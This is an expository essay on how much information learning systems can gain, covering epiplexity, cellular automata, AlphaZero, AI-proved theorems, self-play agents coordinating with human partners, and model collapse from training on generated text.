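One-way functions also make it possible to produce strings that look random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby proved that generators exist if any one-way function does. The software library JAX, for example, makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

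If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, the output has a Shannon entropy of only 256 bits. Kt is also low, because a program containing the seed prints the output quickly. Kt accounts for the time it takes to run the program but not the time it would take someone else to find the seed. The output looks like a million separate coin flips to an observer without the seed.

Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, describes this observer's situation. It starts from a set of models that can both produce samples and calculate the probability of any string within a time limit T. The need to calculate probabilities within T rules out using the generator itself as a model, because that would require working out whether some seed produces the string.

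For a random variable X, let P* be the model that minimizes

|P| + E[ log 1/P(X) ]

The first term is the length of the model's program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data using that program. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the second term for P*. Roughly, epiplexity measures the structure an observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks like noise.

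For a pseudorandom generator G with a random seed, Finzi and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time observer has

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c

S ≤ c + nε

where ε is the largest advantage any efficient test can have. Almost all of the output counts as noise and almost none as structure.

The lower bound on H comes from counting the strings to which any efficient model P gives a probability of at least 2^j · 2^−n. Probabilities add up to 1, so there are at most 2^(n−j) such strings, and a truly random string is one of them with probability at most 2^−j. An efficient test can check whether a string is one of them, so an output of G is one with probability at most 2^−j + ε. Adding these probabilities for j from 1 to n, plus one bit for rounding, shows that the model saves at most 2 + nε bits on average. The bound on S then follows because a model that assigns equal probability to every string already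 gives a total of n + c.

G is deterministic, but its output has nearly n bits of time-bounded entropy while its seed has about k. Time-bounded entropy therefore does not obey a conservation law like Levin's. This doesn't contradict Levin's law, because the extra bits are only apparent randomness, not information about any target.

Finzi and colleagues also proved, assuming that one-way functions exist, that the epiplexity of some random variables grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. They consider this very little compared with what natural data seem to contain.

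### Three cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A network's loss, the number of bits per symbol it fails to predict, usually falls during training, and the area between the loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of how much the network learned. A more rigorous method compares a student network with a teacher network that generates its training data. Finzi and colleagues vary the network's size and the amount of training to find the shortest total description for each computing budget.

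One of their experiments used elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells containing zeros and ones, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell from its own previous value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns a zero or one to each, so there are 256 rules. They trained networks to predict the final row from a random starting row, using data generated by one of three rules.

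Under rule 15, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's previous value. After t steps, the row is the starting row moved t places to the right, with every bit flipped if t is odd. The networks learned this quickly and predicted the result almost perfectly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.

Rule 30 gives each cell its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is a one. The pattern soon looks chaotic, and the networks made little progress in predicting it. Time-bounded entropy was high and epiplexity low, much as for a pseudorandom generator.

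Under rule 54, a cell flips if at least one neighbour is a one. Small moving patterns form against a regular background, collide and interact. The loss fell gradually as the networks learned some of these regularities, but part of the outcome remained unpredictable. This rule had high epiplexity and considerable time-bounded entropy.

Algorithmic information theory hardly distinguishes the three cases. Given the starting row, the final row's complexity is at most the few bits needed to specify the rule and the number of steps, plus a constant. An observer with enough time could ignore the moving patterns and simulate the rule, so the structure that the networks learned from rule 54 exists only for observers who lack the time to do that.

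The result for rule 30 is weaker evidence than the theorem on generators, because it shows only that these networks failed to find a pattern with the training they had. A better method might succeed. In 1991 Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach found an attack on a random number generator based on rule 30 that was practical for seeds of up to a few hundred bits.

### Structure with no bearing on the target

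Epiplexity does not measure whether the learned structure is relevant to anything in particular. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this, although they also found that networks trained on data with higher epiplexity tended to do better on new tasks. A network trained on rule 54 may learn a great deal about colliding patterns but nothing about the password to a vault. Its training data came from a short rule and random starting rows, so by Levin's inequalities its weights have almost no information about the password, except by improbable luck.

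Soltanalian's paper has a small example of the same problem. The evidence is two independent fair bits, B and C, but every future task depends only on B. One system stores C exactly and a copy of B that is wrong one time in ten, for a total of about 1.53 bits of information. Another stores only the noisy copy of B, about 0.53 bits. Both do equally well on every task, because the first system's extra bit is only about C.

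## Chess and mathematics learnt from the rules alone

The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, much as an RSA public key determines the private key. A program that has the rules needs only time to work out the best moves. AlphaZero trained without any human games and overtook a champion chess program after four hours.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability p(a) for each possible move a, together with a number v that predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its parameters start random, so its outputs are useless at first.

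The search improves on the network's predictions by looking ahead. It runs 800 simulations from the current position, each following one line of play through a tree of possible continuations. It favours moves that the network assigns high probability, that have led to positions with high predicted values, or that earlier simulations have rarely tried. At the end of each line, the network evaluates the new position, and the search averages this value into its estimates for the moves that led there. After all the simulations, the share of visits that each move a received gives a new probability, π(a). These probabilities are usually better than the network's own.

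AlphaZero plays both sides of each game and picks its moves at random according to π. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty for large parameters. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. A better network makes the next searches better, and their results in turn provide better training data. The rules supply the only certain answers in this loop, at the ends of games, and training gradually carries them back to earlier positions.

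In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess for nine hours. It played 44 million games against itself on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while 64 newer TPUs trained the network. In a 100-game match at one minute a move, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000. In shogi (Japanese chess), a separately trained AlphaZero beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws. In Go, a third AlphaZero beat an earlier DeepMind program by 60 games to 40.

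### All the information was there at the start

Perfect play has a short definition. If the game is over, the rules give the value of the position s to the player whose turn it is. Otherwise the value is

V(s) = max −V(s′)

where the maximum is over all positions s′ that the player can move to. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A program can compute V by working back from the ends of games, and it eventually halts because the rules on repetition and on moves without progress stop games from going on for ever. This is the minimax algorithm. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and minimax adds little to that.

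Let y be a table that gives the best move in every position, with ties broken by a fixed rule. Chess has about 10^47 positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games. The table would be far too large to store, yet K(y) is only a few thousand bits.

Now let x be AlphaZero's initial state. Since x contains the rules, a short fixed program can compute y from it, so K(y|x*) is at most a constant c and

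I(x:y) = K(y) − K(y|x*) ≥ K(y) − c

No string can have more than K(y) bits of information about y, up to a constant. AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, which determine perfect play, so it had all the information about perfect play before its first game. Levin's inequality holds trivially here because that information was already at its maximum.

A system x can still gain at most K(y|x*) bits of information about a target y. For the sealed computer that has 300 bits of a 1,000-bit password, this is 700 bits, which the law prevents it from gaining except by luck. The law limits learning only when the target is complex relative to what the system already has.

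A sealed program without the rules of chess would be in the same position as the password guesser. If the rules take at least 2,400 bits to describe, its chance of producing them is at most about a constant times 2^−2400. The rule that allows castling doesn't follow from mathematics, so AlphaZero's designers had to supply it. They also supplied a few smaller facts, such as the typical number of legal moves, which sets how much randomness AlphaZero adds to its search.

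Time is the main obstacle to perfect play. A machine that handled 10^18 positions a second would need more than 10^21 years to visit each position once. People have computed perfect play only for endgames with up to six or seven pieces. At 40 milliseconds a move, AlphaZero's 5,000 chips could play about four billion moves in nine hours, if each chip played one game at a time. At 800 simulations per move, that is about three trillion simulations, so AlphaZero examined fewer than one in 10^34 of the possible positions. It plays very well, but nobody knows how close it comes to perfect play.

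AlphaZero also rediscovered a good deal of human chess. Silver and colleagues found that during training it frequently played each of the 12 openings most common among human players in a large online database. Its weights therefore seem to share information with opening books it was never given. Levin's law allows this because the books and the weights both derive from the rules of chess. This explanation does not extend to the habits of a particular human partner, which the rules do not determine.

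### Where the megabytes came from

The trained network has tens of millions of parameters, which take up many megabytes, but the rules and the training algorithm are both short. Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in the parameters came from, and they reject the conclusion that AlphaZero learnt almost nothing.

The weights are large, but the training program, the rules and a random seed together give a short description of them. If the program and rules take 10 kilobytes and the network has 40 million parameters of 32 bits each, the description is about 16,000 times shorter than the weights. Anyone could run the program again and get the same weights.

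This assumes that the seed fixes every random choice. If the choices came from physical noise, or if the outcome depended on which chip finished its game first, the weights could have much higher complexity, but the extra bits would be about the noise, not about chess.

The length of the short description doesn't reflect the computation needed to produce the weights, which was about five TPU-years. Levin's measure Kt includes running time, but only its logarithm. At 10^14 operations a second per chip, the training took about 2^74 operations, which adds only 74 bits to a program of 80,000 bits. Bennett's logical depth describes the situation better. The weights are deep if no program of similar length can produce them much faster, though nobody has proved that none can. If they are deep, downloading them would save someone who has the training program five TPU-years of computation.

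A practical player uses a large network because minimax, though short, is far too slow. Finzi and colleagues observed the same trade-off in a case where the slow method was feasible. They trained networks to predict the state of the cellular automaton rule 54 after 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out every fourth row along the way. With a small computing budget, the direct networks gave the shorter total description of the data, and their epiplexity (the amount of structure they learned) rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. These networks had probably found the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly. In chess, the corresponding budget would have to be large enough to run minimax.

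Finzi and colleagues accept that, with unlimited computing power, the best strategy contains little information, so they do not dispute Levin's theorem. They object to using it as a measure of learning, and they are right. AlphaZero went from random moves to beating Stockfish, and a measure that assigns this no value does not capture what a system has become able to do. The measure can still be used to determine whether the system needed anything from outside, and once a system has the rules of chess, it needs nothing else from outside to learn strategy.

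### Proving a theorem

Mathematics works the same way once the axioms are fixed. A short program can generate all proofs in order of length, so if a statement has a proof, the program eventually finds the first one, and

K(proof|statement) ≤ c

A system that has the axioms and a statement gains no algorithmic information by proving the statement, however surprising the result. Statements that the axioms leave open are the exception. The system can also check whether its proof is correct, since checking a proof is mechanical.

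Blind search is as hopeless in mathematics as minimax is in chess. The AI systems that proved major results in 2026 had been trained on a great deal of human mathematics, so they did not start from the axioms alone.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, about n^(1 + C/log log n) for a constant C, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

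The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The grid construction uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers, and the new proof replaces them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries. It uses infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for this problem. The mathematician Melanie Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that very similar ideas were already in the literature and that the model had not credited them.

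But the literature did not contain the answer, and most mathematicians expected the opposite. A system trained on their writing could correct them because the answer follows from the axioms, regardless of what anyone believes.

### What OpenAI's agents had to work with

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a fuller list of inputs. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's system proved that it can, by showing that a fluid initially at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time while its total energy stays finite.

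OpenAI gave groups of AI agents different versions of the problem, some to prove and others to disprove. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, and OpenAI passed that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Later prompts combined the most useful findings from different groups. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Solving the problem took about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of output.

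The later prompts mostly gave the system its own results, but OpenAI's decisions about where to direct the agents were an external signal, as was the rumour that led to the project. On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a large prize. The rumour was actually about two mathematicians who had solved a version of the problem without viscosity. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. It says it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped train its models, but considers this unlikely.

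None of these inputs changes the amount of algorithmic information, because the axioms and the problem statement already determined the answer. But they could make a large difference to the time needed to find it. The computing needed varies widely between problems. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a broad release of results from October 2026, the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

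### What human mathematics contributed

The running time of universal search doubles with every extra bit in the program it has to find, so outside material can save time by shortening that program. If the search has a library of known mathematics, the program can cite a theorem by its place in the library instead of containing instructions for finding it. A citation that shortens the program by 100 bits speeds up the search by a factor of 2^100. Language models do not search in this way, but they also benefit from not having to rederive known results such as class field theory.

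The theorems in the library follow from the axioms, so they add almost no algorithmic information about mathematics. They store the results of work people have already done, much as AlphaZero's weights store the results of five TPU-years of play. The proofs of 2026 are therefore not evidence that a system could get this far from the axioms alone in any feasible time. AlphaZero learnt chess without human examples, but its network only had to choose among 4,672 possible moves, and every game ended with a definite result. A proof search has no fixed limit on the number of possible steps and may never reach a result.

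Human writing also contains information that does not follow from the axioms, such as what mathematicians mean by their words. This matters when a model translates a proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the AI proof covers all dimensions and depends on a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day.

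Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement expresses what Sogge meant, because that depends on how mathematicians use terms such as "wave" and "dimension". A system without those conventions could not work them out from logic, just as it could not work out the rules of chess.

The axioms also do not indicate which theorems people care about, and almost all provable statements interest no one. The model worked on the unit distance problem because Erdős had posed it 80 years earlier and OpenAI had included it in a test.

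## Self-play agents that meet human partners

AlphaZero could learn strong chess from the rules alone, but an agent can't learn which side of the road people drive on that way. Either side works if everyone uses it, and countries have chosen differently. An agent that trains only by self-play learns from the rules and its own random choices, and neither contains information about which convention a particular group of people follows.

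### One signal out of 1,024

Suppose two partners each choose one of 1,024 signals without talking beforehand, and win if they choose the same one. No signal is better than another. An agent that practises by playing both parts will settle on some signal, say number 618, and then win every practice game. A group of people has settled on a signal by accident. If the group was equally likely to settle on any of the signals, the agent has one chance in 1,024 of matching it, however long the agent practised.

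From the rules, the agent can list all 1,024 conventions that would work, but it needs log 1,024 = 10 bits to identify the one the group chose. Watching one member of the group play once supplies all ten. Counting is more informative here than Levin's theorem, because the theorem's additive constant could exceed ten bits. The theorem becomes useful when a group has many conventions. With 100 independent conventions of this kind, the agent lacks 1,000 bits and is in the same position as a program guessing the vault's password.

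If the agent can play repeatedly with a partner who never changes signal, it can also try each signal in turn until one matches, which takes about 512 attempts on average. The first failure rules out only one signal and provides about 0.0014 bits. The partner may instead notice that the agent always chooses 618 and switch to 618 too. The pair then wins every time, although the agent has learnt nothing about the group's convention.

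Self-play and observation work well together. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained ten agents to cross a grid without colliding. Separate runs produced two incompatible conventions for which side of the road to use. When they added a few observed moves from an existing group to the training, the agents learnt that group's convention. The agents learnt how to drive through self-play and needed the observations only to learn which side to use. Imitating the same few moves without self-play did not work.

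### Cooking with a stranger

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, not knowing an opponent's habits matters little, because a strategy that is optimal against the best opponent does at least as well against anyone else. When two players share a score, however, a move that one player did not expect can ruin a good plan.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and trained a network to imitate the players. One agent then practised with this imitation. Other agents practised only with themselves or with a small population of similar agents.

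Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitation scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01). Before this analysis, Carroll and colleagues removed 41 recordings, including many in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With all the data included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The effect is therefore less certain with people than in the simulations, where it was large.

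The self-play agents' mistakes often came from arbitrary habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen they acted as if everyone would move in one direction for a given task, and kept bumping into people until they gave way. Some players learnt to work around these habits, which may explain why the gap was smaller than in simulation.

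The agent with human data may have done better because it learnt human habits, or because practising with an erratic partner made it more adaptable. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent by self-play in many different kitchens. Other researchers later tried this, as described below.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

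In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and everyone's orders take effect at once. The "no-press" version forbids messages, but players still need each other because an attack often succeeds only if another player orders a unit to support exactly that attack.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without data from human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players and averaged a score of 78% after an adjustment for luck.

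The tests of the seven-player version used bots, some of which had learnt from human games, so they give only indirect evidence about people. If all seven players are equally good, each should average 14.3%. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a strong bot based on human data, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Against six copies of DipNet, a weaker bot also based on human data, DORA scored 22.8% and SearchBot scored 49.4%.

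Two DORAs from separate training runs were also poor partners. When one copy of either played with six copies of the other, it scored between 3% and 8%. The runs used the same rules and method but different random seeds, so each agent must have learnt habits that the rules do not determine. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that started from networks fitted to human games, and it scored 36.3% among six SearchBots. Reinforcement learning could thus make an agent much stronger among human-like players if the agent started from human conventions.

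*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a related remedy, which penalizes an agent for departing too far from a model of human play. In earlier work, this approach predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation and played much better.

### Predicting human chess moves

The move a particular person will make in a chess position depends on that person, even though the best move does not. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues trained nine networks, together called Maia, to predict human moves. Each network learnt from 12 million online games between players in one narrow range of skill. The design came from AlphaZero, but the training target was the move a person had made.

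For each range of skill, the test used about 500,000 positions, leaving out openings and moves made in a hurry. Versions of Stockfish matched the human move 33–41% of the time. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched it at most 46% of the time, and Maia reached 52.9%. Maia was most accurate for players close to the skill level of its training games. Letting it search ahead, which helps an engine win, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

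Leela reached 46% without any human games, and AlphaZero rediscovered popular openings, because people try to win and many of their moves, such as recapturing a piece, follow from the rules. But the rules do not determine which mistakes a beginner will make, and weakening an engine does not supply that information either. Stockfish with a shallow search loses more often, but it usually predicts weak players' moves less accurately than a stronger Stockfish does.

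More human data and better networks have since improved the predictions. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report 57.1% accuracy for Maia-3 and 51.6% for the original Maia on the same 884,049 positions. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts a general model to an individual using a small number of that person's games. According to the paper, accuracy will stay far below 100% because the same amateur may choose different moves in the same position.

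### Avoiding arbitrary choices

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with a new partner without practising together first. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Choosing at random among the nine gives an average of 0.11 points, so both players should choose the tenth, because it is the only lever they can tell apart from the rest.

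Ordinary self-play never finds this answer, because an agent that controls both players can agree with itself on a lever that pays 1. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, prevents this by randomly relabelling the game for one player. It chooses the strategy π that maximizes

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where J is the average score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. A convention such as "pull lever 4" fails under most relabellings, while "pull the lever that pays less" always works.

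"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" also tests its method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Agents trained by a standard self-play method averaged 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one game, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play, which randomly swaps the five colours during training, raised the average with new partners to 15.32. In a small trial, 20 people averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

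Other-Play does not identify an existing group's convention. If a group has always pulled lever 4, an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever will never match it. Other-Play works best when the partner reasons the same way, or when human conventions happen to follow features of the game. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) use such features more directly by training agents to focus on the same conspicuous objects. This improved coordination with unfamiliar partners, but it depends on the partners finding the same things conspicuous.

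### Human conventions in Hanabi

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, compared several methods using simulated human partners, which they built from over 100,000 two-player Hanabi games. The people in those games followed a large shared collection of conventions. The average scores in two-player games were:

| Training method | Human games used | Score |
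|---|---:|---:|
| Self-play | 0 | 10.16 |
| Other-Play | 0 | 13.91 |
| Practice with varied self-play agents | 0 | 14.01 |
| Off-belief learning | 0 | 21.04 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Practice with an imitation of people | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Practice with an imitation of people | about 101,000 | 22.59 |

Off-belief learning came close to the best result without any human data. In the method's basic form, an agent interprets a partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. A hint then conveys only its literal meaning, such as which cards are blue, and the agent can't build a secret code from it. Literal meanings are part of the rules, so people and agents share them from the start.

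The agent still predicted human moves less well than the imitation trained on 1,858 games, with a loss of 1.33 compared with 0.86 (lower is better). This comparison needs care because it treats an agent's own choices as predictions of what a person would do, and an agent can respond well to people without playing like them. The agent that scored 22.59 had a loss of 5.00, although its training partner came from the full human dataset. The small imitation predicted people fairly well but played badly.

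### Practising with many partners

Suppose an agent practises the signal game for several rounds with each of its partners, who between them use all 1,024 signals. It can learn to copy whatever its partner did in the previous round. With a new group, it still has one chance in 1,024 of winning the first round, but it can win every round after that. The agent learned nothing about the new group's signal in training, but it learned how to use that signal once it observes it.

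*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reported the test that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. Agents trained by self-play in many different kitchens cooperated successfully with people in kitchens the agents had never seen. This supports the view that some of the earlier failures came from narrow training and not from a lack of human data. When the kitchen changes often, it is harder for agents to rely on habits such as always using the top pot.

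Changing the kitchen does not remove every arbitrary habit, though. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions handled new positions well but did worse with new partners. With a new partner and new goal positions, an agent trained with varied partners as well as varied surroundings scored about twice as high as the agents trained without varied partners.

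In Overcooked, 73 people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. This agent had the highest average score, although it had not trained in either kitchen. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports good results with people. The method blocks off parts of the game during training, which exposes the agent to many kinds of imperfect partner.

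Zhang and colleagues' agent also learnt about its partner during play. A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal state whether an AI partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The agent used the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but otherwise started a soup in the other pot itself. Its estimates of human partners' skill loosely matched the experience they reported. This information came from watching the partner, so the agent was no longer a closed system once the game began.

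### Language models and invented signals

Language models learn from human writing, so they start with a lot of information about human conventions. That information helps less with a signal that has no established meaning. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal.

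Without an agreed meaning for the light, a guess based on it averages zero points, so Alice should give up points to show the animal, which secures a total of 5. Instead, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each model described its choice as natural. GPT-5.2 gave up points to show the animal in about 75% of cases. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, that share fell to about 5%, and coordination got worse.

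More capable models and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Some small models found the safe option, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. More reasoning did make Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose it more often. A short text of general coordination principles, given to both players in advance, led the models to choose the safe option consistently. The text did not include the meaning of the light, but it stopped the models from relying on an assumed one.

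### A partner who dislikes onions

Varied training prepares an agent only for the kinds of variation it includes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent that had practised with many partners added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Its practice partners had used different conventions, but all were trying to get the highest score. The proposed solution is to add practice partners with their own preferences, such as a taste for tomatoes. The designers then have to decide which preferences to include, and the agent still has to watch its partner to find out which one applies.

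## A language model trained on its own text

Language models get their information about people from human writing, and developers are running short of good text to train on. A model can generate any amount of additional text. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) use the data-processing inequality to work out when model-written text can teach a model anything new.

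### The closed loop

Let X be whatever the model is supposed to learn about, such as the facts that make its answers right or wrong, and let Z be its current weights. The model writes some text, and training on that text alone produces new weights Z′. The text depends on X only through Z, and Z′ depends on X only through the text, so they form a chain:

X → Z → text → Z′

The data-processing inequality then gives

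I(X;Z′) ≤ I(X;Z)

Sampling and training use random numbers, but these are independent of X and do not change the bound. The same inequality holds in every later round, so the model's information about X can never rise above its starting level.

Suppose now that an external signal S, such as a measurement or a human judgement, also shapes the training. Z′ then comes from Z and S together, and the bound becomes

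I(X;Z′) ≤ I(X;Z) + I(X;S|Z)

The last term is the information S has about X beyond what the model already had. When a historian tells a model which of two dates for a treaty is right, the answer supplies one bit if the model had assigned each date a probability of 1/2, and nothing if it had already assigned the right date a probability of 1. The term is an upper limit on the model's gain, because training may not capture all the information in S.

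Li and colleagues also count a frozen judge, a model that scores the outputs and does not change during training, as an external signal. If the judge is a saved copy of the model from the start of training, its scores depend on X only through the starting weights, so they can help the model recover what it has since lost but cannot raise it above its starting level. A judge trained on other data can add more.

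In unfinished work on instruction-following, Li and colleagues trained a judge on its own earlier verdicts in each round, instead of keeping it frozen. The judge had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted, such as a short reply, and decide whether a response complied, without being told the actual requirements. It accepted fewer responses in every round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the responses stayed the same. Li and colleagues give no figures.

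They say the inequality predicts this decline, which goes too far. The inequality would hold equally well if the judge came to accept everything or if its verdicts never changed. Mutual information is also different from accuracy. If a judge rejects every good response and accepts every bad one, its verdicts give as much information about quality as a perfect judge's, since reversing them makes them all correct.

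### One model or an average over many

The closed-loop inequality is Shannon's version, so to measure a model's information about the date of a treaty, we have to imagine many worlds with different dates, train a model in each, and average over them. Levin's inequality applies directly to a single file of weights and a string listing the facts of the actual world.

Shannon's bound is exact, while Levin's allows an increase of K(f) plus a constant, where f is the training procedure. If a programmer puts 500 correct answers into the training script, K(f) includes them automatically. Someone using Shannon's version has to notice that the script depends on X and treat the script as an external signal.

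The constant is negligible compared with a large body of knowledge, but it could be bigger than the information in a single date, so Shannon's version is more useful for small facts. The constant does not build up over the rounds because we can treat the whole series as one computation, as with the program that rewrites itself.

Shannon's and Levin's versions also differ in how they count lucky guesses. Suppose training makes a model commit to random answers to ten yes-or-no questions it knows nothing about. If we repeat the training with 1,024 random seeds, on average one run will get all ten right. Shannon's mutual information is still zero, because the correct answers don't affect the probabilities of the model's answers. By Levin's measure, the lucky run can have about ten bits more information about the correct answers than a typical run, up to the constant. His randomized inequality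 limits the chance of such a gain to about 2^−10 times a constant.

Someone who knows the answers could test all 1,024 runs and keep the best. That choice supplies up to ten bits of information about the answers. A benchmark is therefore an external signal when developers use it to choose between models, even if no model trains on it.

### How rare events disappear

Both versions allow a model's information to stay the same for ever. With perfect training it would, according to Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Suppose a model with distribution Q writes unlimited text, and a successor R trains on it. The successor's average loss is

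H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where D(Q‖R) is the number of extra bits needed to encode text from Q with a code designed for R. This term is zero only if R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. Any decline must come from imperfections in the process.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, identify three sources of error when a model is trained on text from an earlier model. The sample of text is finite, the network may be unable to represent the distribution exactly, and training may not find the best weights. They consider the finite sample the main source.

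*RAG Collapse* (2026) uses a die to illustrate the effect of a finite sample. If you roll a fair die ten times and then reweight it to match the results, there is a 16% chance that no 2 comes up, in which case the new die can never roll a 2. There is a 73% chance that at least one of the six numbers is missing.

Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as V, the probability that two independent draws differ. If N samples become the next distribution, the expected diversity is

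E[V′] = (1 − 1/N) · V

This is because two draws with replacement from the N samples pick the same sample with probability 1/N. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the old distribution, which differ with probability V. With ten rolls per generation, the die loses a tenth of its diversity each generation on average, and after 42 generations its expected diversity is below 1%. Eventually the die always lands on the same number.

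A million samples would reduce the loss to one part in a million per generation, but an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance would still have a 37% chance of being absent from them. Once lost, it cannot come back. Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse. Rare events vanish first, and much later the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

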